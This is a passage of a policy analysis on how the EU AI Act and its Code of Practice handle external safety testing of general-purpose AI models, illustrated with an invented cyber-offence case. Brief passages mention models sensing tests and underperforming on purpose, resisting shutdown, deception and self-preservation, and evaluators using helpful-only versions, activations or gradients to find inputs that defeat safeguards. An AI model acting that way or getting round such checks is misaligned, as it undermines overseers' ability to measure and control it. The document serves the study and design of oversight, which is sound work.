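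On 8 February they send the draft to all 60 members, who have ten days to vote under the rules of procedure assumed here. By 18 February, 33 members have voted for the alert and 8 against, and 19 have not replied. The alert passes with two votes more than the 31 it needs. The panel sends it on Friday 19 February, which gives the AI Office until Friday 5 March.

On 26 February the Office asks which tools the researchers used and how they chose the attacks. The lead author obtains the details and sends them on Monday 8 March. The alert is now complete, and the deadline moves to Monday 22 March.

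On 22 March the Office decides to seek the records of all 100 attempts and informs the AI Board. It could have closed the alert instead, for example if the researchers' attacks had turned out to be much easier than the company's. The Commission sends the request on 24 March and gives the company until 14 April to answer. If the records show that faulty tools spoilt some of the attempts, the Office can consult the Board and rerun the tests itself.

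The Office decided eight weeks after the researchers published their result. The model has been on the market with ordinary filters the whole time, and the Office has not yet tested it or seen the company's records.

### Whether the threshold is too high

Eight weeks is a long time if criminals are already using the model, and the Office could have closed the alert after that. A vote among 60 part-time experts may seem a poor way to warn of danger.

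The case for a high threshold is that an alert can harm a company before anyone has proved anything. If the alert becomes public, customers may delay contracts and investors may sell. The company has no right to be heard before the panel votes. If the Commission later moves towards fining it, the company gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, but its right to see the file doesn't cover the panel's internal documents. Requiring a majority also prevents a few members with ties to a rival or a campaigning organisation from speaking for the whole panel.

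These are good reasons for a threshold, but they do not clearly justify one as high as 31 votes. An alert has no direct legal effect on the company, and the AI Office can close a weak one before the company has to answer anything. A threshold of 20 votes, the number needed for a request for information, would already stop small factions from issuing alerts. But the Office is free to ignore the panel, and could more easily dismiss an alert that 40 of the 60 experts had not supported. Requiring a majority therefore gives the panel some weight with the Office.

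A lower threshold would not have saved much time in the example either. The vote took ten of the 56 days, while the alert spent 31 days at the AI Office, including the ten days it waited for an answer. A shorter voting deadline for urgent cases would help a little. In an emergency, members can call the Office, which can act without an alert.

The AI Office's discretion is the more serious weakness. When the Office shares the panel's concern, it can act on an informal warning, so a formal alert matters most when the two disagree. The Office is also most likely to close an alert in those cases, and it can do so without giving the panel reasons or telling the Board. The Commission could fix this by applying its existing rules on the panel's requests for information to alerts as well. Those rules require written reasons for a refusal and regular reports to the Board.

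## When the Code of Practice requires an external evaluation

In the invented case, the model had been on the market for ten weeks when the AI Office decided to ask for the company's records. An outsider who tested the model before release might have found the problem before any criminal could use it. Appendix 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators do this kind of testing, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one or the signatory fails to find a qualified evaluator. The company itself judges whether an exception applies, and the AI Office may learn of that judgement only when the model comes out.

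### What the evaluators have to do

A signatory must run its own tests as well as the external ones. In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter, the duty to use external evaluators applies to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory has to consider at least four risks, and few organisations know enough about computer networks and biological weapons to test for both. A company may therefore need several evaluators for one model.

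The external tests must meet the same standards as the company's own. They must be rigorous and reproducible, and they must draw out what the model can do with the tools and effort that a likely attacker would use. They must also examine the safeguards, in more depth the more the company's decision depends on them. In the cyber case, an evaluator could rerun the simulated attacks with better tools and then try to get past the filters on requests and answers.

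The Code does not set a minimum number of external tests or require evaluators to repeat the company's own tests. One narrow test for each risk might satisfy the wording of Appendix 3.5. But Measure 3.2 requires methods that suit the model and the risk, and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a company that relied on such tests alone would risk breaching the Code.

The timing of external evaluations follows from Measure 1.2, which makes them part of the full assessment before release. Appendix 3.5 does not mention release dates. The requirement applies again at each later full assessment, for example when the company gives the model new tools that materially change what it can do. The company need not repeat work that is still appropriate, so it can sometimes reuse an earlier external test. The quick checks that companies run during development do not need external evaluators,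 so a company could use a new model internally for months before any outsider tested it.

The Code requires external evaluators only to run tests, not to review the company's risk scenarios, tiers, safety margin or conclusion that the risk is acceptable. An evaluator in the cyber case could report that the model completes 61 attacks instead of 47, but nobody has to ask them whether 50 is a sensible threshold. Measure 8.1 mentions outside auditors, who could review how the company manages risk, but only "as appropriate" and "if available".

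### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2 of the chapter requires much less than proof for this exception, although Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes it as covering a model "already proven comparably safe".

The company starts by choosing a safe reference model, which must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed a full assessment under the Code, with an acceptable result and a Model Report that has reached the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models, but makes this assumption about other models only if the company has everything needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. In practice, this rules out most rivals' closed models. There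 must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference model, one risk at a time. Three conditions apply:

1. The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher on "light-weight benchmarks", which are quick standard tests, within "a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
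3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

It must also allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

The requirement on general capabilities narrows the exception. A new flagship model that is much better at mathematics and programming than its predecessor would fail the second condition, even if its score on a cyber benchmark was unchanged. The exception is more useful for smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, and for the many models that will cross the Act's compute threshold long after more capable models have been released. If a company has already released a model that can complete 20 of the 100 attacks, a second model with the same abilities probably adds little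 danger, and the few qualified evaluators could spend their time better elsewhere.

Under the exception, the company can skip the external evaluation but must still run its own tests. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release to look for that risk. It doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report either, so the public might never see the comparison.

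### What equal scores can show

Suppose the company in the cyber case wants to use its previous model as the reference. That model completed 47 of the same 100 attacks, as many as the new one. For simplicity, assume that these attacks are the cyber benchmark and that general scores have not risen.

Two models with equal scores may still differ in capability. If each attack is an independent trial, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about seven points. Suppose the old model's true success rate is 47% and the new model's is 52%, above the company's 50% threshold. The new model would still score no higher than the old one about a quarter of the time.

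A loose reading of the allowance for a margin of error would even reward poor testing. With only 25 attacks, the standard error of the difference would be about 14 points, and a company could dismiss a large increase as noise. The word "negligible" suggests a stricter reading, in which a company has to run enough tests to make the margin itself small. The safety margin supports this reading. To be 95% confident that the new model was no better at hacking than the old one, the company would need it to score about 12 points lower, at 35. The Code does not prescribe this calculation. The company could reduce the required gap by running more attacks or repeating each one.

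More tests with one attempt at each attack could still miss a difference between the two models. The old model might complete the same 47 attacks every time and never the other 53, while the new one has a 47% chance of completing each of the 100. Both would score about 47 with one attempt at each attack. With five attempts, the old model would still complete 47, but the new one would complete about 96. This difference matters because criminals can usually try again. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that developers have reported five-attempt results in some tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Code requires companies to match the effort of likely attackers, including on the benchmarks used in the comparison, so a company that ran each attack once would not have met that standard.

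Equal scores are also uninformative when a test is too easy. If both models answer 98 of 100 security questions correctly, the test cannot show which is the better hacker. A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform, a form of deception that the Code tells companies to minimise. Capability benchmarks do not measure a model's tendencies, which matter a lot for loss of control. A model can be no more capable than its predecessor and still be more inclined to resist shutdown. The third condition covers tendencies, but mainly through differences the company knows about. The company's own full evaluations should reveal some of these differences if it looks for them.

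Even a perfect comparison would show only that the new model is no more dangerous than the reference model. If the same faulty tools distorted the tests of both models, both scores would be too low by a similar amount. The reference model may not have had an external evaluation either, if the company failed to find an evaluator for it. A reference model from before July 2025 may not have had any assessment under the Code, although a year or more of use without serious incidents is some evidence of safety.

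Appendix 2 also does not expressly stop a company from using an exempt model as the reference for the next one. Five increases, each too small to count, could add up to a material one without an external evaluator testing any of the five models. The ban on ignoring "other reasonable grounds" should stop this at some point. A clearer rule would require companies to compare each new model with the last one that an external evaluator tested.

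The exception is easiest to defend when both models are far below a dangerous level. If they completed 11 and 12 of the 100 attacks, errors of several points would hardly matter. If both completed 47, three below the threshold, the same errors could change whether the model is judged to need strong safeguards, so equal scores would be a weak reason to skip an external test. Appendix 2 distinguishes between these cases only through the safety margin that the company chooses.

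A reference model can also lose its status later. Suppose the independent researchers who got the new model to complete 61 attacks run the old one with the same tools, and it completes 58. The company then has reason to believe that the old model's risk is unacceptable. It has six months to find another safe reference model or to complete everything the exception let it skip, including the external evaluation. It must act faster to meet the Code's general duties to update the Model Report and mitigate unacceptable risks.

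### When a company fails to find an evaluator

A company that cannot use the exception for similar models must look for an external evaluator. It may go ahead without one only if it fails to appoint anyone qualified "despite using early search efforts" and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a search effort. A company could argue that writing directly to every known specialist is just as good. The Code sets no notice period, so "early" and "promptly" are the only guides to timing.

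For the tests themselves, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. For a release on 11 January 2027, a company that used a 20-day call followed by 20 days of testing would have to open the call by 16 November 2026. That date leaves no time for Christmas, choosing an evaluator, negotiating a contract or acting on the results, so September or October would be more realistic. A company that opened its call in December would struggle to show that it had searched early.

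A search can also fail after the company has found a candidate. An evaluator who needs confidential business information counts as qualified only after agreeing to protect it, so the exception can apply if the two sides cannot agree on confidentiality. The Code does not mention fees. A company that offered too little money might get no serious applicants, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the company had really searched.

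If the search fails, the company must take into account the "potential additional uncertainty" when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The natural way to do this is to widen the safety margin. In the cyber case, adding one point to the company's two-point margin would lower the effective threshold from 48 to 47, and the model would need the strong safeguards.

That gives the company a reason to search properly, because a favorable external evaluation could spare it expensive safeguards. But the Code doesn't set the size of the addition or require a company to express it as a number. A company could write that it had considered the uncertainty and found its existing margin sufficient.

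A failed search for an evaluator does not delay the release, and the AI Office does not have to supply one. But the company has to search again when it next carries out a full assessment, because it has no earlier external test to rely on, unless the exception for similar models applies.

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger companies that EU law calls small mid-caps, are not exempt, but they may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources". They may also include less detail in the Model Report if they lack the capacity for more. The Code doesn't specify whether support could include money or an introduction to an evaluator, and the AI Office can refuse to provide any. Few small companies can afford to train a model above the compute threshold, so the provision will probably matter more if the cost of computing falls and the threshold stays the same.

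### What reaches the AI Office

The Model Report must include any available reports from the external evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and the company does not have to endorse them. The company must explain why it chose these evaluators and describe the access and resources they received. It can instead have the evaluators send that description directly to the AI Office, which makes it harder for the company to play down a rushed test.

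The Code does not require evaluators to write a report, so if they give their findings only in a meeting, the company may have no document to attach to the Model Report. The company must still include test results and random samples in the Model Report, and these should cover external tests as well as its own. It may need the evaluators' help to provide the samples, because it cannot store or analyse their test runs without permission. The company may redact the Model Report only where national security laws require it, which could affect tests for weapons risks that use classified information.

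The AI Office may also receive the evaluators' findings after the release. If the company in the example delayed the full Model Report for as long as the Code allows, the Office would receive it on 1 February. The interim version must explain whether and how external evaluators influenced the release decision, but it does not have to include their reports. For three weeks, the Office might therefore have only the company's description of what the evaluators contributed.

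Measure 7.4 requires a company to justify its use of an exception "if no independent external evaluator was involved". For the exception for similar models, the company has to show how both the reference model and the new model meet the conditions. But a company that found an evaluator for cyber offence and none for harmful manipulation could argue that an evaluator was involved, so it need not explain the failed search. That reading would defeat the purpose of a duty that applies to each risk, and the Code's own rules favour interpretation by purpose. The AI Office can ask for the company's records of its key decisions, but it would have to notice the omission first.

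Companies must consider external results when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, because Measure 4.1 requires them to take account of everything they gathered in the risk analysis. The evaluators have no veto. If they had reported 61 successful attacks before release, the company could still have preferred its own count of 47, for example because it thought the evaluators' attacks were too easy. It would have had to explain in the Model Report how their input affected the decision and why the risk was acceptable. A two-point margin would have been hard to justify given the gap between the two scores.

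### How the duty changed during drafting

The AI Act itself does not require external testing. Recital 114 says providers should test their models, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The drafters and the companies argued over how much weight to give each half of that phrase.

The first draft of the Code, dated 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". It named the AI Office and suitable third parties as possible testers, and also allowed experts to review the company's evidence, framework and safety report. But the draft left open when testing would be appropriate and who would be qualified to do it, and acknowledged that the evaluation industry was immature.

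The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* questioned whether the Office had the necessary expertise. It also pointed out that the Commission could make the Code, including its external tests, binding across the EU. The Omnibus has since removed that power.

Companies objected that qualified evaluators were scarce and that the tests could be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which they would need an outsider's permission to release a model. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) offered a compromise that limited the duty to certain risks. A company needed external assessors for a risk unless it had the expertise to assess the risk itself and could show that its model was no more dangerous than those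 already on the EU market. The drafters stressed that the results were due only at release and that companies could disagree with them. A company that disagreed had to say so in its Model Report, which the final Code does not require as explicitly.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), dated 11 March, extended the duty to every systemic risk that a company identified, whether or not the company had in-house expertise. It kept an exception for similar models, gave a public call of at least two weeks as an example of how to search for assessors, and delayed the duty until 2 November 2025. After complaints, the draft no longer listed the AI Office as a possible tester, although the Office could still recognise assessors. The drafters explained that they had never meant that the Office would necessarily take part before release, and that companies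 could choose their own assessors.

Industry was still dissatisfied. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reported that trade bodies called the external assessments "burdensome". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that external assessment should be optional. Its main legal argument was that Recital 114 lets companies choose between internal and external testing. It added that there were few expert assessors and no settled way to validate their tests, so a mandate would use up scarce safety staff without a clear benefit.

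The legal argument against requiring external evaluations is weaker than the practical one. The recital permits internal testing "as appropriate", so a code can reasonably set out when internal testing is not enough, and a company that disagrees does not have to sign. The shortage of evaluators was a real difficulty, but it is a better reason to exempt companies that search for an evaluator and cannot find one than to make every external test optional.

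In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) proposed requiring external assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They compared internal testing to companies setting and marking their own exams, and pointed out that the EU already requires outside checks on boilers, syringes and the largest online platforms. They also argued that small European firms can't demand safety certificates from the large companies whose models they build on, and that a firm rule would encourage new evaluators to enter the market. Boilers are an imperfect comparison because inspectors have established standards for them, while evaluators have far fewer for AI models. The large platforms are a better comparison, since Soder and Oueslati noted that their outside assessors were also new to the work.

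The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the safeguards in the third draft were weaker overall than in the first. But it welcomed the changes that made it harder for companies to "self-exclude" from external assessment.

The final Code, published in July 2025, kept external evaluation as the default and dropped the grace period. Its example of a public call lasts 20 business days, the four weeks Soder and Oueslati had suggested. But it also kept the exception for similar models, which they had not wanted, and made it easier to use by letting companies disregard minor increases in capability. The exception for failed searches also became broader, because it now applies when a company fails to "appoint" a qualified assessor, rather than to "identify" one as in the third draft, and this can cover failed negotiations.

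The evaluators' task was reduced the most. The third draft required independent "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while the final text requires only the model evaluations. Under the third draft, an assessor in the cyber case could have insisted on examining the threshold of 50 and the two-point margin, but under the final Code an evaluator can examine them only if the company agrees.

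## Who may act as an external evaluator, and with what access to the model

An external evaluator with poor tools and two days of access would probably confirm the company's score of 47 in the invented cyber case. The Code therefore sets conditions on who may test the model and what the company must give evaluators, but leaves many details open.

### What makes an evaluator qualified

Appendix 3.5 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute edition, sets three conditions for external evaluators. They must have significant expertise in the risk they are testing for, and skill and experience in evaluating models. They must have appropriate information security. If they need commercially confidential information, they must also have agreed to protect it.

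The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Penetration testers, who break into computer networks at the owners' request, may never have evaluated a language model, and AI researchers who have built several benchmarks may not know how a real attack unfolds. Appendix 3.4, which covers evaluation teams in general, gives examples of suitable qualifications: a PhD or recognised publications relevant to the risk, a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years of work in a directly relevant field. The team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the risk, so penetration testers and AI researchers could qualify together even if neither would alone.

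Evaluators don't need a licence, and the company itself decides whether they qualify.

The Code requires independence in addition to the three conditions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which the AI Office published on 21 October 2026, describes independence as freedom from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

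### The AI Office's scoring proposal

The AI Office wants to turn these requirements into scores, and in June 2026 it invited experts to discuss them (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). It looked for organisations with experience evaluating general-purpose models or a strong record of published work on the subject. It selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended an online workshop on 15 July.

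At the workshop, the AI Office proposed a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants' feedback was positive overall, but they raised questions and concerns. They suggested ways to clarify the scoring system and criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Office replied there and in the report it released in October.

Both kinds of independence are matters of degree, which is a reason to score them rather than use a pass or fail test. An evaluator could afford to lose a provider's contract that brought in 5% of its income, but probably not one that brought in 60%. A provider that held a few shares in an evaluator would have less influence over its management than one that appointed half the board. But a high score for expertise should not make up for a low score for independence. Otherwise, a provider's own subsidiary could outscore a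 slightly less expert outsider.

The selection criteria favoured organisations that evaluate models, so many of the people commenting on the scores may later receive a score themselves. They have an interest in criteria they can meet, but they also know the work best.

The scores have no legal force of their own. The European Commission presents the October report as the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. The Code does not mention scores, so a company may appoint an evaluator with a low one. But the Office checks companies' compliance, and its officials will presumably have these criteria in mind when they read a company's reasons for choosing an evaluator. Signatories also accept that they must interpret the Code in accordance with "any AI Office guidance on the AI Act", though a company could argue that a workshop report with provisional views is not guidance.

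The scores should matter less for providers that have not signed. In its announcement, the Office traces the role of external evaluators to Article 55(1)(b) of the Act, although that provision does not mention them. The workshop did not cover the scientific panel or the experts the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model. The European Commission's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026), the procedural regulation of July 2026, sets separate rules for the appointed experts.

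Strict criteria could also make it easier for a company to reject every candidate and release its model without an external evaluation. Public ratings of individual evaluators would make this harder, because a company could hardly claim that nobody suitable was available if the AI Office had given high ratings to several firms with free capacity.

### Access before release

Appendix 3.4 entitles evaluation teams, inside or outside the company, to adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the version with the fewest safeguards. Some developers have a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. If evaluators in the cyber case got only the public version and it refused 40 of the 100 attacks, the score would understate what the model could do for a criminal who got around the refusals. The evaluators would still need the public version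 to test the safeguards.

Access can also include the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Reading it can help evaluators tell a model that lacks a skill from one that refuses or deliberately underperforms, although this reasoning does not always reflect what drives the model's behaviour.

The remaining items concern the model's internals. Logits are the raw scores a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, and evaluators can convert them into probabilities. If a model writes a particular dangerous command in one of every 1,000 answers, evaluators who can only read the answers would need about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. With the logits, they could calculate the probability of that exact command in a single run. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and gradients show how small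 changes would alter its output. Evaluators can use both to search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards.

The words "as appropriate" give companies room to refuse some of this. Companies must also consider the security risks of deeper access and protect the model during the tests.

Evaluators should also receive information, including the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation), relevant training data, test sets and past results. In the cyber case, the company's own test set would be particularly useful, because an evaluator could rerun the same 100 attacks with better tools and find out whether the independent researchers' score of 61 was due only to easier attacks. With the training data, an evaluator could check whether the model had already seen the answers to a test.

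The Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most tests. That time has to cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing faults, running them and analysing the results. The company must also provide enough computing for long runs and repeats, and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that lower the scores artificially. Such faults may have spoilt the company's own tests in the example. The company may rely on the evaluators' assurance that they have enough staff.

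### Access and legal protection after release

Measure 3.5 requires a company to give an "adequate number" of external evaluators free access after the model reaches the market, unless the exception for similar models applies. The evaluators must have access to the most capable version on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' chains of thought where available. The company can provide access over the internet, on its premises or on its own hardware, or by publishing the model's parameters. It must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants, and it can set stricter criteria for the version with the fewest safeguards.

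This lets researchers, such as a university team with a new method, apply without waiting for the company to contact them, as they must before release. But the company still selects the evaluators, and the Code does not set a minimum number of them or give rejected applicants a way to appeal.

Under the same measure, the company may not respond to these evaluators' tests or published results with "legal or technical retaliation", such as suing them or cutting off their access. It may use their results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it needs their permission to train a model on their test runs.

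The protection applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also not deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they must collect only what is necessary and delete it as soon as they can. They must also follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which may delay publication for up to 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

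In the cyber case, if the independent researchers had obtained their access under Measure 3.5 and reported their score to the company on 25 January 2027 instead of publishing it that day, the company could have delayed publication until 8 March, more than two weeks after the panel's alert. Some delay is reasonable, because a published attack method helps criminals until the company has fixed the weakness. But the Code does not expressly let evaluators warn the AI Office or the panel in the meantime. A sensible procedure would allow confidential warnings, since they would not make the findings public.

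### How much access is enough

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to make the Code's idea of "appropriate" access more concrete. They proposed three levels, each of which combines access to the model with information about it:

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They can query the model and read its answers, with minimal information | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
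| AL2 | They also see some internals, such as probabilities or activations, with substantial information | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | They have full access, including gradients and the ability to train the model further, with comprehensive information | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the tests |

Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues believe that their access levels correspond to these three standards, but this is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

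AL1 may be too low for most evaluations that the Code requires. Many minor updates will need no external evaluation because they fall under the exception for similar models. Where the Code requires one, Appendix 3.2 calls for at least state-of-the-art methods of drawing out the model's capabilities, and mentions further training as one of them. AL2 is therefore a more natural starting point, and a company that offered only AL1 for a new flagship model would have to explain how evaluators could meet that standard.

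The main objection to deeper access is security. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators could use the model's probabilities to infer details of its design, or misuse a version without safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time.

They argue that companies can manage most of these risks. An interface can let evaluators analyse a model's internals without letting them copy its parameters. Companies can also use temporary accounts, record what evaluators do, keep sensitive documents in a supervised room and appoint one employee to coordinate the work. Other industries already use many of these measures. Some of the more ambitious technical tools, which would let outsiders analyse a model without seeing its secrets, are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large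 models.

### What companies gave evaluators in 2025

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the external testing of models from eight developers. It found no mention of external tests for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The table below covers the other five. The testing time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Model | External testers | Longest access before release | Deepest reported access | Right to publish |
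|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Queries to an early version | After company review, with possible redactions |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nine organisations, including METR, SecureBio and British and American government institutes | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only or base version | Approval needed for tests before release, but not for independent tests of the released model |
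| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Queries with safety filters off | Google wrote the reports |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Unnamed | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base version | After company review, with possible redactions |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Not given | Helpful-only or base version | Without approval after release |

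None of the five companies reported giving evaluators activations or gradients. All of this access was "black-box" as Charnock and colleagues use the term, meaning that evaluators send requests and read the answers. Several companies did, however, remove safeguards.

Only xAI clearly exceeded the Code's 20 business days. Evaluators had three weeks with GPT-5, which would be 15 business days at most, and less than five business days with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google's figure could be above or below 20. But xAI's entry comes from its own survey answers and does not identify the testers, so outsiders cannot check whether they were qualified or what they did with the time.

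Coverage of risks was also uneven. The two organisations that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for signs of misalignment, such as deception or attempts at self-preservation, which bear mainly on loss of control. The comparison lists no external tests of that model for biological weapons, cyber offence or harmful manipulation. GPT-5's testers covered biological, chemical and cyber risks as well as deception and sabotage. Google's testers covered cybersecurity, weapons risks, autonomous systems and societal risk.

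Microsoft, one of the nine organisations that tested GPT-5, is a major investor in OpenAI and sells its models. Its specialists may be excellent, but it would be hard to describe them as free from financial ties to OpenAI. Without Microsoft, OpenAI would still have had eight named testers, more than any other company in the comparison. Those eight included the British and American government institutes.

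OpenAI's external tests finished after many of its staff had begun using the model, while xAI and Z.ai reported finishing theirs before broad internal use. Google's external testers gave the company their analyses and data, and Google's own experts then rated the severity of the problems and wrote the reports. If a company followed Google's practice under the Code, the AI Office might not receive any report written by the evaluators themselves.

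These figures are a baseline from before enforcement and do not establish any breaches. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out before the duties began to apply in August 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out soon after, when companies had had little time to adapt to the final Code. The comparison found no external tests for three developers, none of which is a signatory to the Code.

### Embedded evaluators and the right to publish

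In autumn 2026 the debate moved on to "embedded" evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 describes them as independent outsiders with employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Such evaluators could examine a model before the provider finishes training it and notice problems the provider had not asked them to look for.

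In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training. But *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays the accounts of two people familiar with the talks, who said the two companies sought strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish until at least 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Proposals included having company staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two companies at once.

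Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised only weeks earlier to let evaluators work freely. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes only secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

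A company can correct an evaluator's misreading of a result by commenting on a draft, so it does not need a veto. Anthropic's distinction is understandable, since a new firm is more likely to misread a result. But a veto is also most harmful with a new evaluator, because readers have no earlier work to help them judge whether the published version is complete.

The Code does little to settle this dispute. The 30-day limit on delays appears in Measure 3.5, which covers access after release. Before release, Measure 7.4 leaves evaluators in control of publishing their findings but does not expressly prevent a contract from giving the company a veto. Because existing confidentiality agreements take precedence over the measure, a badly drafted contract could keep a report from the AI Office, although the Commission could still demand the information under Article 91.

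The AI Office plans to discuss these questions at an online workshop in January 2027. It treats the criteria discussed in July as a baseline for embedded evaluators and asks what other criteria they should meet. It also asks on what grounds a company might redact or delay a report, and whether the report should show what the company removed and how the removals affect the conclusions. It has not decided whether public qualification tiers for embedded evaluators would be useful, or who should grade them.

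### Evaluators whom the company chooses and pays

Under the Code, the company chooses its evaluators and may pay them. Google pays its testers for their time, and Anthropic pays Faculty. According to the headline of an earlier Next Web article that Stan links to, Anthropic acknowledged when announcing the arrangement that this is not how it should work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published in September 2026, objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is overstated, because the British and American government institutes that tested GPT-5 are not vendors and do not depend on fees from AI companies. But they still needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the model before release.

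Evaluators themselves have proposed safeguards. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, and has more than 100 signatories. Under its conditions, AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and payment must not depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control. Each company should also embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree. Faculty would have to meet the condition on other business despite belonging to Accenture, a large consultancy that helps companies adopt AI.

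These conditions reasonably allow ordinary fees, since a test can take a team of specialists a month and few of them could work unpaid. A fixed fee that the company pays in advance gives evaluators less reason to please it than a fee that depends on the result, but evaluators who want another contract still have some reason to please it.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that evaluators' own rules miss this problem. He criticises AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluations that the Forum published in December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum (Transluce, *Governance*). Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consultancy and pending job offers. He also says that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does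 not expressly forbid control by one, and that it cannot stop a company from using future access to influence current findings.

Better rules could close most of the gaps in the employment check. The AI Office could ask evaluators for a declaration of interests like the one scientific panel members complete. It could also require a waiting period before evaluators take jobs at companies they have tested. The European Commission lists these waiting periods and the rotation of individual evaluators among the possible subjects for January.

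Future access is a harder problem, because even a government institute or charity that refuses all fees needs the company to let it test the next model. The ban on retaliation in Measure 3.5 should stop a company from closing an evaluator's account after a critical report, but it probably does not oblige the company to invite the same evaluator back a year later. The company could easily find a respectable reason for choosing someone else.

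However, a company has to explain its choice of evaluator in each Model Report, so AI Office officials could compare the choices over several years and notice if it dropped evaluators after every critical evaluation. Evaluators also have reputations to protect. If the independent researchers' score of 61 held up, an evaluator that had confirmed the company's 47 would have to explain the difference to its other clients. But both checks are slow, and the second depends on someone else testing the same model.

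A more direct solution is to stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse for accreditation and funding, which could collect money from AI companies and pay evaluators itself. The European think tank interface had earlier proposed that the AI Office accredit and oversee evaluators. Accreditation alone would guarantee a minimum standard, but companies could still pick the most agreeable accredited firm. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to models, evaluators would no longer risk losing their next contract by writing a critical report.

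The Code requires neither scheme, but it would not prevent signatories from setting up a clearinghouse themselves. It already encourages them to share evaluation methods and infrastructure.

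## The AI Office's power to evaluate a model itself

An external evaluator can test a model before release only if the company agrees, and the scientific panel has no power to test one. The AI Office can insist on access, because the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Four articles of the AI Act set out the Commission's powers, roughly in order of severity: requests for information (Article 91), evaluations (Article 92), measures up to withdrawal from the market (Article 93) and fines (Article 101). The Commission doesn't always have to use a milder power before a stronger one.

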